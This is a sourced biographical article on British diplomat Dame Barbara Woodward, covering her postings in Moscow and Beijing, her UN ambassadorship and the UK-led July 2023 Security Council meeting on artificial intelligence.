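# Dame Barbara Woodward: diplomatic career and work on artificial intelligence at the United Nations

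## Education and career in Russia, China and London, to 2020

Dame Barbara Woodward is a British diplomat who was Ambassador to China from 2015 to 2020 and then represented the UK at the United Nations in New York until 2025. On 1 December 2025, according to her official biography, *Dame Barbara Woodward GCMG OBE*, she became Deputy National Security Adviser (International) at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the work of government. Artificial intelligence became part of her work in New York, when the UK held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023. By then she had spent nearly thirty years in the Foreign Office, mostly on Russia, the European Union and China. (The Foreign Office is the UK foreign ministry, called the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, or FCO, until September 2020 and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development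 Office since.)

The Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) are permanent and can each veto a resolution, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and the holder chairs the Council and can propose meetings on subjects of its choice. A Permanent Representative is the ambassador who heads a country's mission to the United Nations and speaks for its government there. When Woodward got the job, the BBC's *UK names new top diplomat to United Nations* described the holder as the UK's most senior diplomat at the organisation.

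### From Suffolk to the Foreign Office

Woodward grew up in Suffolk, in a family of farmers, auctioneers and estate agents. In a 2018 profile for the *East Anglian Daily Times*, Don Black wrote that her father led an advance landing party on D-Day and won the Military Cross. She was the first of her immediate family to go to university, according to *Dame Barbara Woodward*, a University of St Andrews page from her unsuccessful 2026 candidacy for Chancellor. She studied history at St Andrews from 1979 to 1983 and captained the swimming team.

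Woodward formally joined the Foreign Office eleven years after that degree. She spent part of the intervening time teaching English in China, first in Tianjin, in the north, and then in Wuhan, in the central province of Hubei. She was in China by 1986, the date of a photograph in FCDO's *HMA Barbara Woodward riding a bike in China in 1986* (2017). In *Happy New Year of the Rooster!*, a blog post from her time as ambassador, Woodward (2017) remembered colleagues in Wuhan inviting her home for noodles at Chinese New Year in 1987, before she took a train to Xi'an. She later completed a master's degree in international relations at Yale in 1990. She does not seem to have had a settled plan to become a diplomat. In *British Ambassador's speech at Alibaba Global Conference on Women and Entrepreneurship*, she said in 2015 that nobody had ever ruled a career out for her, but that it had taken her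 some time to hear about the sort of things she could do.

Published accounts disagree about when Woodward joined the Foreign Office. Merrick (2015), in *Barbara Woodward*, an interview for the *Independent on Sunday*, wrote that she entered its fast stream for graduate recruits in 1990, and Black also gave 1990. The Foreign Office gave 1994 in the CV it attached to *Change of Her Majesty's Ambassador to China* (2014). That CV probably explains the discrepancy, because it shows that she worked in the Foreign Office before she joined it. From 1991 to 1993 she belonged to the Cabinet Office's European Fast Stream, which trained officials for work on European policy. The Cabinet Office lent her to the Foreign Office's EU directorate, where she worked on Britain's 1992 presidency of what became the EU.

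One early job is missing from that CV. Sarah Hildersley, a former colleague, told Anthony (2025), for the *Observer* profile *Barbara Woodward*, that Woodward had been deputy head of the Know How Fund, a British aid programme meant to help former Soviet-bloc countries become market economies and liberal democracies. This is consistent with *Ambassador Woodward named UK's new Permanent Representative to the UN*, in which the British Chamber of Commerce in China wrote that she began her career on foreign aid policy. Neither source gives dates for the job.

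### Moscow and the Chechnya hostages

Woodward worked on commercial and political matters at the embassy in Moscow from 1994 to 1998, first as Second Secretary and then as First Secretary. These are junior and middle ranks. A first secretary typically handles a subject for the embassy, reports on it to London and deals with the host government's officials. The best-known episode of her posting was a kidnapping.

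Camilla Carr and Jon James were British aid workers who had gone to Chechnya to help children traumatised by its war with Russia, which ended in 1996. Masked gunmen seized them on the outskirts of Grozny, the capital. A minister gave the date in Parliament as 3 July 1997 (Hansard, 1997). The British government refused to pay a ransom. Tony Blair raised the case with President Boris Yeltsin that October and again on 9 January 1998, according to ministers' answers in Hansard. In March 1998 Chechen commandos tried to free the pair but failed, in a gun battle that killed up to three people. The Independent's *After 14 dark months in a lawless land* named Arbi Barayev, an Islamist commander hostile to the Chechen government, as the probable leader of the kidnappers.

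The couple were released on 20 September 1998. Boris Berezovsky, a Russian businessman and former minister with strong Chechen connections, brought them out by private jet. The Jamestown Foundation's *British Hostages Released* reported that the British ambassador, Sir Andrew Wood, credited him with a central role. British officials denied offering a ransom, but outsiders did not know at the time whether Berezovsky had paid one. Foreign Office officials admitted that they had heard of the release only that morning, according to The Independent's *Hostages arrive home after 14 months*.

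Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, nevertheless said on the night of the couple's return that Moscow embassy staff had been working in Chechnya to get them out ever since the kidnapping. Her colleague Tony Lloyd, however, said in Hansard (1998) that the Foreign Office, the embassy and the Metropolitan Police had met the Chechen authorities outside Chechnya, mostly at British request, over this case and a later kidnapping of four other men. Britain had also given the Chechen investigators some non-lethal police equipment.

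The London Gazette (1998), the government's official journal, listed Woodward on 31 December among the new Officers of the Order of the British Empire (OBE). The entry gives her former job in Moscow but no reason for the award. Her later biographies connect the OBE to her part in securing the hostages' release. The connection is believable, and the same honours list included an MBE for Christopher Hunter, who headed the charity that employed the hostages and was a leading campaigner for them. But none of these accounts describes what she did. The safest reading is that she was one of a group of officials who kept up contacts for more than a year, and that Berezovsky, rather than the embassy, arranged the final handover.

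### London, Beijing and the Border Agency

Back in London, she moved to European policy. In 1998–99 she was in the team negotiating Agenda 2000, a package of reforms to budget and farm spending meant to prepare the EU for new members from central and eastern Europe. She then headed the section on EU enlargement until 2001, and for the next two years was deputy head of the department for human rights policy. Her official biography also mentions experience of the UN in Geneva and New York. The 2014 CV lists no posting to either city, so she probably did this work from London, most likely in the human rights job, since the UN's human rights bodies meet in Geneva.

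She returned to China in 2003 as Political Counsellor, in charge of the Beijing embassy's political work. From 2007 to 2009, including during the 2008 Olympics and Paralympics, she was Deputy Ambassador, a role that involves running the embassy day to day and standing in when the ambassador is away. She also volunteered with Hua Dan, a social enterprise that uses theatre in its work with migrant women.

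From 2009 to 2011 she was International Director of the UK Border Agency, the part of the Home Office that then handled visas, immigration and border control. The agency's international side ran the visa operation overseas. When the government announced her UN appointment in 2020, the BBC and the Guernsey Press' *Dame Barbara Woodward appointed UK Ambassador to the UN in New York* mistakenly called her a former international director of "UK Border Force". Her official biography, the 2014 CV and the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of United Kingdom Presents Credentials* all use "Border Agency", and Border Force became a separate organisation only in 2012, after she had left.

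In October 2011 she joined the board of the Foreign Office as Director General, Economic and Consular. The consular side of the job involved helping British citizens in trouble abroad. On the economic side, according to her official biography, she restructured the department's "approach to economic diplomacy", meaning the use of embassies to win trade and investment. This was good preparation for Beijing, where her first task would be trade.

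### Ambassador to China, 2015–2020

Woodward took up the post in February 2015, the first woman to hold it. She told Merrick that trade and investment were her top priority, but that a strong and lasting economic relationship would need further reform in China, more open markets (especially in services) and "further progress on the rule of law". She thought nobody could yet say where China was heading politically in the world order.

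Her first year went well for the policy she had to carry out, the "golden era" in relations with China that George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, was promoting. Prince William toured China in March 2015, and on a visit to Chongqing in April she called 2015 a golden year, according to the Foreign Office's *New British Ambassador Barbara Woodward visits Chongqing* (2015). President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Britain in October, during which British and Chinese companies signed about £30 billion of deals, according to BritCham China's *Eight of Ambassador Woodward's Greatest Achievements*. In May 2016 a camera caught Queen Elizabeth II telling a police commander that Chinese officials had been "very rude to the ambassador", meaning Woodward, during the state visit.

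BritCham China's list is a business group's farewell tribute, so it is generous, but it shows what the commercial work involved. Theresa May visited China in 2018, and China agreed to lift its ban on British beef. The UK was a country of honour at that year's import fair in Shanghai, where 50 British companies exhibited and Woodward gave Xi a light bulb that transmits data by light waves. The two governments held three rounds of their Economic and Financial Dialogue, the regular talks between finance ministries, and in 2019 launched a link between the London and Shanghai stock exchanges. An embassy prepares and lobbies for all of these things, but ministers, regulators and companies conclude them.

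Her official biography makes the larger claim that her five years in Beijing saw "a doubling of UK-China trade to $100 billion". The end figure is about right, but the doubling does not fit other figures from the period. BritCham China put trade at £56 billion in 2014 and £80 billion in 2019, a rise of 43%. The chamber gave no source, though Merrick's figure of £60 billion in early 2015 is close to its 2014 figure. In dollars, trade rose by only around a tenth, because the pound fell sharply after the 2016 Brexit referendum. It went from about $92 billion to $102 billion, at average exchange rates of roughly $1.65 in 2014 and $1.28 in 2019. A doubling to $100 billion would require a starting figure of $50 billion, or some £30 billion, about half of what either source reported.

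Hong Kong may account for part of the discrepancy. Caroline Wilson, Woodward's successor in Beijing, told the China-Britain Business Council's magazine that trade with mainland China and Hong Kong reached £104.5 billion in 2019. That is 87% more than the 2014 figure, but the two are not comparable because the 2014 figure covers only the mainland. In any case, growth in trade over five years depends mostly on what Chinese consumers and British companies want to buy, on exchange rates and on tariffs. British exports to China rose by 58% in the chamber's figures, which do not separate the embassy's contribution from these other factors.

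Her personal role is much clearer in the embassy's work on women's careers. She told the Alibaba conference in May 2015 that she wanted to make something of being the first woman in the job, and she became patron of Inspiring Women, a scheme that sends volunteers into schools and universities to talk about their working lives. The embassy later ran a campaign called Be Yourself, which BritCham China said she "personally drove". By September 2019, she said in *Standing Up for Women* (Liu, 2019), 50 companies had each pledged a specific change, such as flexible hours or a set share of women among new engineers, and another 20 were waiting to join. The embassy did not check whether companies kept their pledges. She said the campaign was "not a police force" and that some of the results would take years to appear.

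By her last year the golden era was over. *U.K.-China relations are at a critical point* (Elegant, 2020) described a slide into conflict over technology and geopolitics. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the former British colony. The UK government called the law a breach of the treaty under which it had handed the territory back. In July UK ministers banned British telecoms companies from buying new 5G equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, after the end of the year, and ordered them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. As CBBC Focus noted, Wilson arrived that autumn to tensions over Hong Kong, Huawei and human rights abuses in Xinjiang, where China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs.

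The Independent's *Dame Barbara Woodward* (2025) reported that her time in Beijing had drawn criticism for a perceived reluctance to challenge the Chinese government, and had earned her the nickname "Beijing Barbara". Her public language was friendly. Her 2017 New Year post celebrated the state visit, the Shakespeare anniversary and a display by the Red Arrows, and mentioned no disagreement. But a New Year greeting would be unlikely to mention one, and an ambassador who wanted a harder line would have had to argue for it in private, since in public she spoke for a government that was courting Chinese investment. Judging the criticism would require knowing how far she pressed Chinese officials in private, which her public speeches cannot show.

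The pandemic took up her final months in the post. BritCham China credited her and a small team with securing more than 22 million items of protective equipment and over 1,000 ventilators for the National Health Service while governments around the world were competing for Chinese supplies.

After her OBE, Woodward received three honours in the Order of St Michael and St George, which the Crown uses mainly for diplomats. She became a Companion (CMG) in 2011 and a Dame Commander (DCMG) in 2016, both for services to UK–China relations. In the 2026 New Year Honours she became a Dame Grand Cross (GCMG), the highest rank, for services to foreign policy. St Andrews describes her as the first female diplomat to receive that rank. By then she had spent five years in New York, having moved there directly from Beijing in August 2020.

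## Leading the UK Mission to the United Nations, 2020–2025, and the move to the Cabinet Office

The Foreign Office announced on 6 August 2020 that Woodward would succeed Karen Pierce, who had become ambassador to the United States earlier that year. Dominic Raab, then Foreign Secretary, praised her "formidable intellect and dynamic diplomatic skills" in a comment carried by the Guernsey Press.

Accounts of when Woodward started differ because the handover took about four months. Wikipedia's biography counts her term from the day of the announcement. But the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of United Kingdom Pays Courtesy Call on Secretary-General* shows that she presented her credentials, the documents that give an ambassador formal authority to act for a government, only on 2 December. Wikipedia's *Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom to the United Nations* shows that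 Jonathan Allen ran the UK Mission between Pierce and Woodward, so December is the better date for the start of her work there.

Britain had left the European Union in January 2020, and interviewers asked whether it would now have less influence. Woodward said in LBC's 2021 *UN envoy* that the government was feeling "gung ho" about its place in the world. She cited Britain's permanent seat on the Security Council, its membership of the G20 and NATO, and its roles that year as G7 president and host of the Glasgow climate summit.

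### Who spoke for the UK

Much of what an ambassador says in the Council is a national statement, which sets out the government's position regardless of who delivers it. Woodward's speeches there are therefore good evidence of British policy but rather weak evidence of her own opinions.

Ministers usually came to New York for the meetings the government most wanted people to notice. Woodward presented each month's programme to the press, handled disputes over procedure and chaired much of the regular business. In July 2023, James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, was due to chair the meetings on Ukraine and artificial intelligence, while Woodward chaired one on the Middle East. UNA-UK's *UN APPG welcomes Dame Barbara Woodward, UK Permanent Representative to the UN* includes a photograph of the Middle East meeting. Her deputy, James Kariuki, took the UK's seat when she did not. From January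 2024 the mission also had a separate ambassador to the General Assembly, Archie Young, according to his official biography, *Archie Young CMG*.

### The months in the presidency

Each Security Council member holds the presidency for a month about every 15 months, and the UK held it four times while Woodward was in New York. Each time, the UK chose a few meetings as its main, or "signature", events.

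- February 2021: climate change and COVID-19 vaccines. The Council was still meeting by video. Woodward described the agenda as three "Cs" (climate, COVID-19 and conflict) in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for February*. Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, was due to chair the climate debate and Raab the vaccines meeting, according to IIEA's *Ireland and the UN Security Council*, a bulletin from a Dublin think tank.
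- April 2022: vaccines again, and justice for victims of sexual violence in conflict. Russia's invasion of Ukraine overshadowed both.
- July 2023: Ukraine, sexual violence in conflict, and artificial intelligence.
- November 2024: Ukraine and Sudan. David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, was in the chair when Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Sudan that the UK had written with Sierra Leone.

The vaccine work led to resolution 2565, which the Council adopted during the first of these months and which called for fairer distribution of vaccines in conflict zones. The UK used its next presidency to review progress. Lord Ahmad, the minister responsible for the UN, chaired the review, according to *Programme of Work for April 2022* (2022) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

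Artificial intelligence was thus the subject of one signature event across the four months. Its nearest forerunner was a small event. Security Council Report's *April 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) mentioned "Sofa Talks" that the UK planned for 8 April at Greentree, an estate outside New York, where members would informally discuss using data and technology to prevent and resolve conflicts.

A president also has to fit chosen topics around meetings the Council must hold anyway. In April 2022, these included the quarterly debate on the Middle East, a monthly meeting on Yemen and separate meetings on Syria's politics, humanitarian needs and chemical weapons.

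### Ukraine

From 24 February 2022 the UK's main aim at the UN was to get Russia to stop its invasion and leave Ukraine. The Council could not order this, because Russia could veto any such resolution and did so on the second day of the war. A British ambassador could still contest Russia's account in public and seek votes in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

On 18 March Russia used a Council meeting to repeat its allegation that Ukraine was working on biological weapons with American help. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the UN knew of no such programme. Woodward (2022), in *We urge Russia to stop this invasion now*, dismissed the allegation as nonsense and returned to the effects of the war, including the 3 million refugees who had fled to neighbouring countries.

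The presidency gave her a more active role two weeks later. Russian troops had withdrawn from Bucha, a town near Kyiv, leaving the bodies of civilians in the streets. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for April* records that Woodward, opening the UK's month, spoke of "harrowing" pictures of people shot in the head with their hands tied behind their backs. Russia called Bucha a Ukrainian "provocation" and twice asked for a Council meeting on 4 April, but the UK refused both times. When the Council met on 5 April, with Woodward in the chair, the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, protested before members had adopted the agenda. CNN (2022) broadcast the exchange live.

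Russia had a procedural case, because the Council's provisional rules require the president to call a meeting when any member asks for one. But the rules set no deadline, and the delay was only a day. It mattered mainly because it let Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, speak first. He described the killings on 5 April at the Council's first meeting on Bucha, which would otherwise have been a meeting called by Russia to blame Ukraine for them.

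Nebenzia had also told reporters on 4 April that what was happening in Ukraine was "warfare", in which nobody could rule out harm to civilians. Woodward quoted this to the Council in her statement *Condemning Russia's continued aggression towards Ukrainian civilians*, just after the UK's month-long presidency ended.

The results were mixed at best. Two days after the Bucha meeting the General Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, as the UK and many other governments had wanted. In June 2023 Russia became the first permanent member of the Security Council to be listed for abusing children in the Secretary-General's annual report on children and armed conflict. Woodward welcomed the listing at her July press conference, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. She was not hopeful about the Black Sea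 Grain Initiative, an agreement that let Ukraine export food by sea. She said Russia "plays brinkmanship with the food on people's tables" whenever the deal came up for renewal. Russia pulled out on 17 July, the day of the UK's high-level meeting on Ukraine.

None of this ended the war in Ukraine. In February 2025 the Council adopted an American resolution calling for a swift end to it, but the text did not blame Russia, and the UK abstained. Woodward's successor, MacIntosh (2026), was still setting out the British position to the Council on 9 November 2026 in *Along with our partners we will stand with Ukraine*.

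### Aid to Syria

Since 2014 the Security Council had authorised the UN to take aid across Syria's borders into areas outside government control without the Syrian government's consent. Russia, Syria's ally, had used its veto to cut the number of crossings. By 2023 the authorisation covered only one, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, and was due to expire on 10 July. The government had allowed the UN to use two more crossings after the earthquake that February, but it could withdraw that permission.

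Woodward had recently travelled to Syria and described the need there as "overwhelming", according to the United Nations. She told reporters that if it were up to the UK alone, the Council would authorise at least three crossings for at least 12 months. She presented this as a question of access for aid and said the Council had a duty to do the right thing.

The UK got much less than it had sought. Brazil and Switzerland, which led the negotiations, proposed a nine-month compromise, and Russia vetoed it on 11 July. Only Russia and China voted for a Russian draft of six months. The Syrian government then offered to let the UN use Bab al-Hawa for six months. Aid could move again, but only with the government's consent. The Council had set up its system so that aid would not need that consent.

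The presidency did not help much here. A president decides when to call a vote and can give negotiators an extra day or two, but has no additional vote and cannot override a veto.

### New permanent seats

Vetoes of this kind are one reason many governments want to change the Council, though British proposals focused on its membership. At the same press conference, Woodward backed permanent seats for India, Brazil, Germany and Japan, along with permanent African representation. "It's high time the Council entered the 2020s," she said, arguing that countries with more influence now than in 1945 should have a place. When a reporter asked about an Arab seat, she said the UK had limited its support to those four countries plus Africa, and that the African representation could include an Arab African state.

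This was government policy, and it did not change when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. *Dame Barbara Woodward DCMG OBE speaks to APPG on UN* (Vaz, 2025), an MP's account of a briefing in Parliament, recorded the same list in March 2025. In a statement on reforming global governance that year, *The United Kingdom remains deeply committed to the United Nations*, Woodward also told the Council that the UN was "falling short of its founding mission" to prevent war.

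No new permanent member had joined the Council by the time she left. Enlarging it requires an amendment to the UN Charter, which two-thirds of the General Assembly must vote for and two-thirds of member states must ratify, including all five permanent members. China has long opposed a seat for Japan, so a British declaration of support could not have been decisive. The UK also gave up little by making it, because the proposal leaves Britain's own seat and veto unchanged. The declaration probably helped relations with India and Brazil.

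By 2024 Gaza had joined Ukraine as a top priority in her work. When she briefed parliamentarians that March, she focused mainly on those two wars, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. She also described the investigations into UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and the negotiations for a UN summit that September. The audience asked about Sudan, Afghanistan and the "Veto Initiative", under which the General Assembly holds a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto.

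### Leaving New York

In May 2025 Woodward was mentioned as a possible head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The Independent reported that she was a candidate and that she had been accused of being "less than robust" when China sanctioned several MPs who had criticised its treatment of the Uyghurs. China imposed those sanctions in March 2021, seven months after she had left her post as ambassador in Beijing, so the dates do not fit if the accusation was about her work there. The MI6 job went to Blaise Metreweli, who was already an officer in the service.

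That same month the government named Christian Turner, the Foreign Office's political director, as the next Permanent Representative. He was to start at the end of the year, according to the FCDO's *Change of UK Ambassador and Permanent Representative to the United Nations*. Woodward's term ended on 3 October 2025, the day of her farewell call on the UN Secretary-General, and Kariuki took charge of the mission.

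Turner never took up the UN post because the government chose him as ambassador to the United States instead in December (Markson, *Christian Turner named as next ambassador to the US*, 2025). The government named a second successor, Dame Sarah MacIntosh, in May 2026, and the FCDO's *Change of UK Ambassador and Permanent Representative to the United Nations* (2026) gave that summer as her starting date. The UK therefore went more than half a year without a Permanent Representative in New York.

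### Deputy National Security Adviser

Woodward became a Deputy National Security Adviser on 1 December 2025, two months after leaving the UN post. Turner and MacIntosh, the two people named to replace her, had each held the same role before getting the UN job.

The National Security Adviser, who was Jonathan Powell when Woodward joined, advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet on foreign policy and threats to the country. His deputies divide the subjects, and Wikipedia's *National Security Adviser (United Kingdom)* lists Woodward under international affairs and Matt Collins under intelligence, defence and security. The work is mostly advice and coordination inside government, along with talks with foreign officials. Unlike a Permanent Representative, a deputy adviser has no regular occasion to speak in public.

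Her best-documented work in 2026 is a meeting with Andžejs Viļumsons, the most senior official in Latvia's foreign ministry, who visited Britain on 25 and 26 March. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that he held talks with Woodward, the Europe minister Stephen Doughty and Sir Oliver Robbins, then head of the Foreign Office. The subjects included support for Ukraine, the defence of NATO's eastern flank and sanctions on Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry its oil in defiance of Western restrictions. The ministry listed the subjects of all three conversations together, so it is unclear which ones Woodward discussed.

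A record this thin is normal for the office. In April 2026 an MP asked why Powell had met Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister. Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, said that such meetings were often sensitive and that the government "does not routinely comment on them", according to Parallel Parliament's *Jonathan Powell and Wang Yi* (2026). The same practice presumably applies to Powell's deputies.

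Woodward has kept the job through a change of Prime Minister. Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, who succeeded Sir Keir Starmer, named his first cabinet in July 2026. Plans for a new Office for the PM and Cabinet under Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, followed a day later, according to Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Woodward's official biography, *Dame Barbara Woodward GCMG OBE*, still listed her as Deputy National Security Adviser (International).

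## Putting artificial intelligence on the Security Council's agenda, July 2023

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023, during the UK's third Council presidency in Woodward's term. The meeting was titled "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security".

### Choosing the subject

The choice followed from the UK government's plan, announced on 7 June, to host the first major global summit on AI safety, where "key countries", technology companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, sponsored the summit. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast published on 2 July, described the Council meeting as apparently part of a broader British campaign to draw attention to the technology.

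The UK government's press release for the day of the meeting, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, supports that reading. It presented the session as coming ahead of the summit and advertised the British AI industry, which officials estimated contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed over 50,000 people. Ministers therefore had their own reasons to want AI on the Council's programme, and the idea probably did not come from the UK Mission alone. The Council also gave them an audience certain to include China and Russia, along with elected members from Africa, Latin America and the Gulf.

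James Kariuki, Woodward's deputy, talked about the plan before she did. In an interview on 27 June for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), he said the UK wanted "a serious discussion" of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how international cooperation could promote its safe and responsible use. Despite the headline, Kariuki did not propose any UN body to oversee AI in the published interview. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was promoting that idea.

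Security Council Report's *Programme of Work for July 2023* (2023) lists AI first among the month's three signature events. The other two were on sexual violence in conflict and on children and armed conflict. The ministerial meeting on Ukraine was formally a regular briefing, although the UK gave it at least as much prominence.

The July 2023 meeting was the Council's first formal meeting solely about AI. British speakers repeatedly called it the Council's first discussion of the subject, but members had discussed AI before. On 17 May 2021, China organised an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of members outside the Council's formal agenda, with Kenya and Mexico. It covered emerging technologies in general, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021). Members agreed that AI and drones could give peacekeepers better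 data and a clearer view of events around them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*. The Council had also held formal meetings on cybersecurity and on technology in peacekeeping in 2021, and on technology and security in 2022, and AI came up in some of these.

### Woodward's press conference on 3 July

Woodward presented the programme to reporters on the day the Council adopted it. In UNifeed's *UN / UK Presser* (2023), a video report from the UN, she called the AI meeting "our signature event this month". According to the United Nations, she said the UK, like many other countries, recognised that humanity stood "on the precipice of this gigantic technological leap forward". She then spoke about both benefits and dangers.

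She spent more time on the benefits, which VOA's *UN to Hold First Meeting on Potential AI Threats to Global Peace* (2023) covers most fully. She said AI could help UN development programmes, improve humanitarian aid operations and assist peacekeepers. It could also support conflict prevention, partly by collecting and analysing data. She added that it might help close the gap between developing and developed countries.

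When a reporter asked Woodward to say more about the meeting, she said it was not difficult to imagine what would happen if autonomous weapons went unregulated, or if somebody put AI in control of nuclear weapons. These are separate dangers, though PassBlue combined them as "the unregulated use of nuclear weapons". Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, and she was arguing that they need rules. Her nuclear example was about giving AI a decision that people now make.

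Both examples fit another remark she made that day. According to Mugtama's *UN Security Council to debate AI on July 18, says UK envoy* (2023), she said AI was not itself an actor, because humans deploy and direct it and can see its risks. "So that's why we need to have a debate in the Security Council," she concluded. This was a sensible argument to make to diplomats, because if the danger comes from what governments and armed groups do with a technology, it resembles dangers the Council already deals with.

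She mainly appealed for cooperation, saying that no country could manage AI alone and that "this is going to take a global effort". She described the Council meeting modestly, as a chance for the 15 members to hear experts and start a discussion, and pointed to Sunak's summit as the place for "a truly global multilateral discussion". This was slightly awkward to say at the UN, which has 193 member states, because the summit was only for invited countries. Brazil and Ghana later made a related point about the Council.

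Three days later, in an online meeting with civil society groups, she included AI's potential and its harms among the month's priorities. WFUNA's *Civil Society Dialogue with Ambassador Dame Barbara Woodward* (2023) lists the questions that followed on Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, children in conflict and climate change, but none on AI.

### New briefers and a concept note

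On 2 July, Security Council Report forecast that the two outside experts would be Demis Hassabis, head of the London-based AI company Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Woodward named no experts on 3 July. By 14 July the UK had settled on Jack Clark, co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

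The UK does not appear to have explained the change, and scheduling conflicts are as likely a cause as any. Like the old pair, the new one had one speaker from a Western AI company and one from China. But an academic who worked on AI ethics had replaced an investor, and the head of the best-known AI company based in Britain was no longer speaking.

The final names appeared in a concept note, a short paper that explains a meeting's subject and the questions members should address. Woodward (2023) sent it to Guterres with her *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* and asked for it to be circulated as a Council document, which was numbered S/2023/528. Her signed letter is only three sentences long and contains no argument. She wrote that "the United Kingdom has prepared a concept note", so the note is a government paper that she transmitted, and its wording should not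 be attributed to her.

The note begins with the technology. It describes a move from AI built for specific tasks to models that can do many kinds of work with text, images and speech. It then turns to the opportunities for the UN, some of them quite specific:

- monitoring ceasefires in real time and making mine clearance more accurate
- letting mediators consult large groups of people at once in local languages and dialects
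- forecasting where people will flee, as the UN refugee agency was trying to do with a system called Project Jetson
- checking compliance with sanctions and helping to stop the spread of weapons

It also covers drug discovery, weather prediction, financial crime and education, on the grounds that development contributes to stability.

The UK began the section on risks with the most serious one, writing that many leading experts had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. The note covers this in a single sentence and does not explain how it might happen. It then lists dangers from the newest existing systems, including cyberattacks, the design of weapons of mass destruction and the misuse of biology. The longest discussion is of disinformation, where the UK cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information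 severely affected their work and threatened their safety. The UK also warned that attackers could hijack poorly secured AI systems.

The note covers military AI in general terms but leaves out Woodward's two examples from 3 July, autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons. The omission made little difference, because Guterres, Zeng and several members raised both subjects at the meeting.

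Three guiding questions followed for members to address:

1. How can they promote safe and responsible AI that helps maintain peace, while also using it for sustainable development?
2. How can AI improve the UN's own peace and security work, and what protection will peacekeepers and peacebuilders need against its effects?
3. How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI will make conflict and instability worse?

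The UK's most practical suggestion was that members take account of AI when they write mandates and resolutions on other subjects. It did not propose a treaty, a new institution or a resolution on AI.

### The meeting on 18 July

UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows Woodward talking with Cleverly, Guterres and Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, just before the meeting. Cleverly opened the session at 10.05 and drew members' attention to Woodward's letter and the concept note. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists three briefings, followed by the British statement and then speeches by the other 14 members.

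Guterres asked for more than the other speakers did. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model, and said he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year. He wanted governments to finish negotiating a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control by 2026, and urged them to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons.

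Clark and Zeng spoke by video, according to ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press report. Clark argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies. He compared developers to people building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". He said there were no standards yet for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety, so governments had to rely on companies that knew far more than they did. He urged governments to invest in their own tests, because rules would fail if nobody could measure what a system could do. Clark was himself a company executive, and the AP noted a common suspicion that regulation would suit large AI companies by making compliance too expensive for small ones. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), Clark later took the invitation as a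 sign that AI had gone from a policy "backwater" to a concern of the major powers.

Zeng said that current AI had no real understanding and that people should not trust it to make decisions for them. He also addressed the gravest risk in the concept note more directly than the other briefers did. He told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that it might take decades to find a way to make a superintelligent system protect people. He suggested that the Council consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security, but none of the members who spoke after him took up the suggestion.

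Cleverly then gave the UK's national statement. Cleverly, in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, set out four principles for AI:

- **Open:** it should support freedom and democracy.
- **Responsible:** it should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights.
- **Secure:** it should be safe and predictable by design, and protect property rights, privacy and national security.
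- **Resilient:** the public should be able to trust it, and critical systems must have protection.

These differ from the five principles in the government's March white paper on AI regulation, which included fairness, transparency and a means of redress. The white paper was mainly about how British regulators should treat companies, while Cleverly described the kind of technology the UK wanted to see in the world. His first principle was unlikely to win agreement in the Council. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said soon afterwards that countries should be free to govern AI in line with their own national conditions. He also complained that certain developed countries were forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology.

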